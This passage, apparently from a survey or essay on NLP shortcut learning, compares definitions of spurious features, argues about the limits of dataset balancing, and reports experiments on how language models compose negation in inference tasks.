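The two papers disagree less than they appear to. XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one input is 1, meets Gardner and colleagues' condition because neither input predicts the output by itself. Yet changing either input always changes the output, so both have a PN of 1. Data can therefore be free of single-feature correlations and still require a model to use every feature. Both Gardner and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues consider it a mistake to use a word in isolation. They still disagree about whether a dataset maker should remove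 the correlation between "amazing" and praise when the data contain it.

Eisenstein separates two easily confused goals, neither of which implies the other. The first is that a feature should be uninformative, meaning that it does not predict the label by itself. The second is that the label should be invariant to the feature, meaning that changing the feature in a text never changes the correct label.

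Take invented reviews that consist of a food, a verb and an adjective, such as "the pizza is delicious". Half are about pizza and half about sushi, and half are positive. Eisenstein lets a number α control how often pizza gets praise:

P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2.

With α = 0.6, 80% of the pizza reviews are positive. The word "pizza" is therefore informative about the label, but the label is invariant to it because the same opinion about sushi would be equally positive.

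Suppose that some reviewers express themselves through negation, as in "isn't disappointing" for praise. Let β₊ be the share of positive reviews without negation and β₋ the share of negative reviews without it. "Isn't" is uninformative if β₊ = β₋. "Delicious" is uninformative if β₊ = 1 − β₋, because it then appears equally often in positive and negative reviews. Both conditions hold only if β₊ = β₋ = 0.5, so half of all reviews must use negation. If 10% of the reviews with each label use it, "isn't" is uninformative, but 90% of the reviews with "delicious" are positive.

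Even in the perfectly balanced case, adding "isn't" or changing the adjective reverses the opinion, so the label depends on both. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features that help predict the label even though changing them doesn't change it, such as "pizza". These correspond to Joshi and colleagues' irrelevant features.

Eisenstein also points out that many researchers feel a model should learn to link "delicious" with praise but not "isn't" with criticism. Neither goal supports this distinction, because both words affect the label in this example and both can be informative.

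*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that shortcut features still have no agreed formal definition, and proposes a relative one. A feature is a shortcut with respect to another if the model wrongly relies on it more, which shows in examples where the two conflict. By this definition, the word "not" is a shortcut only when a model relies on it over better evidence in the text, which is close to Joshi and colleagues' position.

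### The limits of balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky object to balancing as a general remedy in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. Their two-word reviews showed that balancing single words is not enough, and the same problem recurs with longer phrases. If the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes everything a model could learn from. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones.

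They also consider complete balance undesirable, because people rely on defaults when a text leaves something out. Someone who reads that a friend received a gift assumes that the friend was pleased, despite exceptions. A model trained on a dataset in which gifts please people only half the time would not learn this default. They exclude social stereotypes from this argument because defaults do harm there.

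Filtering out easy examples has worked only temporarily. On HellaSWAG, a common-sense test built this way, early models scored 47% and later ones 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky read this as an arms race in which larger models find subtler correlations. The scores alone don't establish that, since larger models may also have more common sense.

Their alternatives include training data with more negation and sarcasm, fewer large fine-tuning datasets, and models that can decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or criticism. The model had to choose between two labels and could not decline to answer. It labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence, and three highlighting methods all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words.

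The argument is strongest against removing every correlation, which hardly anyone attempts. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some correlations and improve generalisation, and the later experiment with rewritten SNLI premises showed the same.

### Negation in newer models

Joshi and colleagues expected large language models to handle necessary cues better, because they know more constructions and can work without a biased training set. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, tested this for negation. A model reads an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and decides whether a claim is true, false or unknown. Let m be 1 if both sentences describe the same event and 0 if they do not. Let p be +1 for a sentence without negation and −1 for one with it. The correct answer depends on

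r = m × p(assumption) × p(claim),

where +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means unknown. For the claim "John visited PlaceA", r is 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1, so the claim is false. If the claim is about PlaceB, r is 0 with or without the negation. If both sentences about PlaceA contain "not", r is +1. Negation is therefore necessary when the events match, but it never determines the answer alone.

Three of seven open-weight models scored above 85% on all the tests. The researchers then gave two of these models three assumptions at once, only one of which matched the claim. Adding or removing "not" in the matching assumption shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as the same change in one of the others. For Phi-4 Mini, the ratio was 15. A model that only counted negations would have reacted equally to all three.

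Doan and colleagues also took the part of a model's internal state that seemed to record whether the claim was negated and copied it from one prompt to another. In their hardest control condition, the answer changed as the formula predicts in 88% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 77% for Phi-4 Mini. These models evidently store negation separately from the content and combine the two.

The sentences were short and artificial, and the internal patterns carried over only partly to MNLI examples. The other four models scored below 60% on pairs whose events did not match. The correct answer for these pairs is "unknown", whether or not either sentence contains "not".
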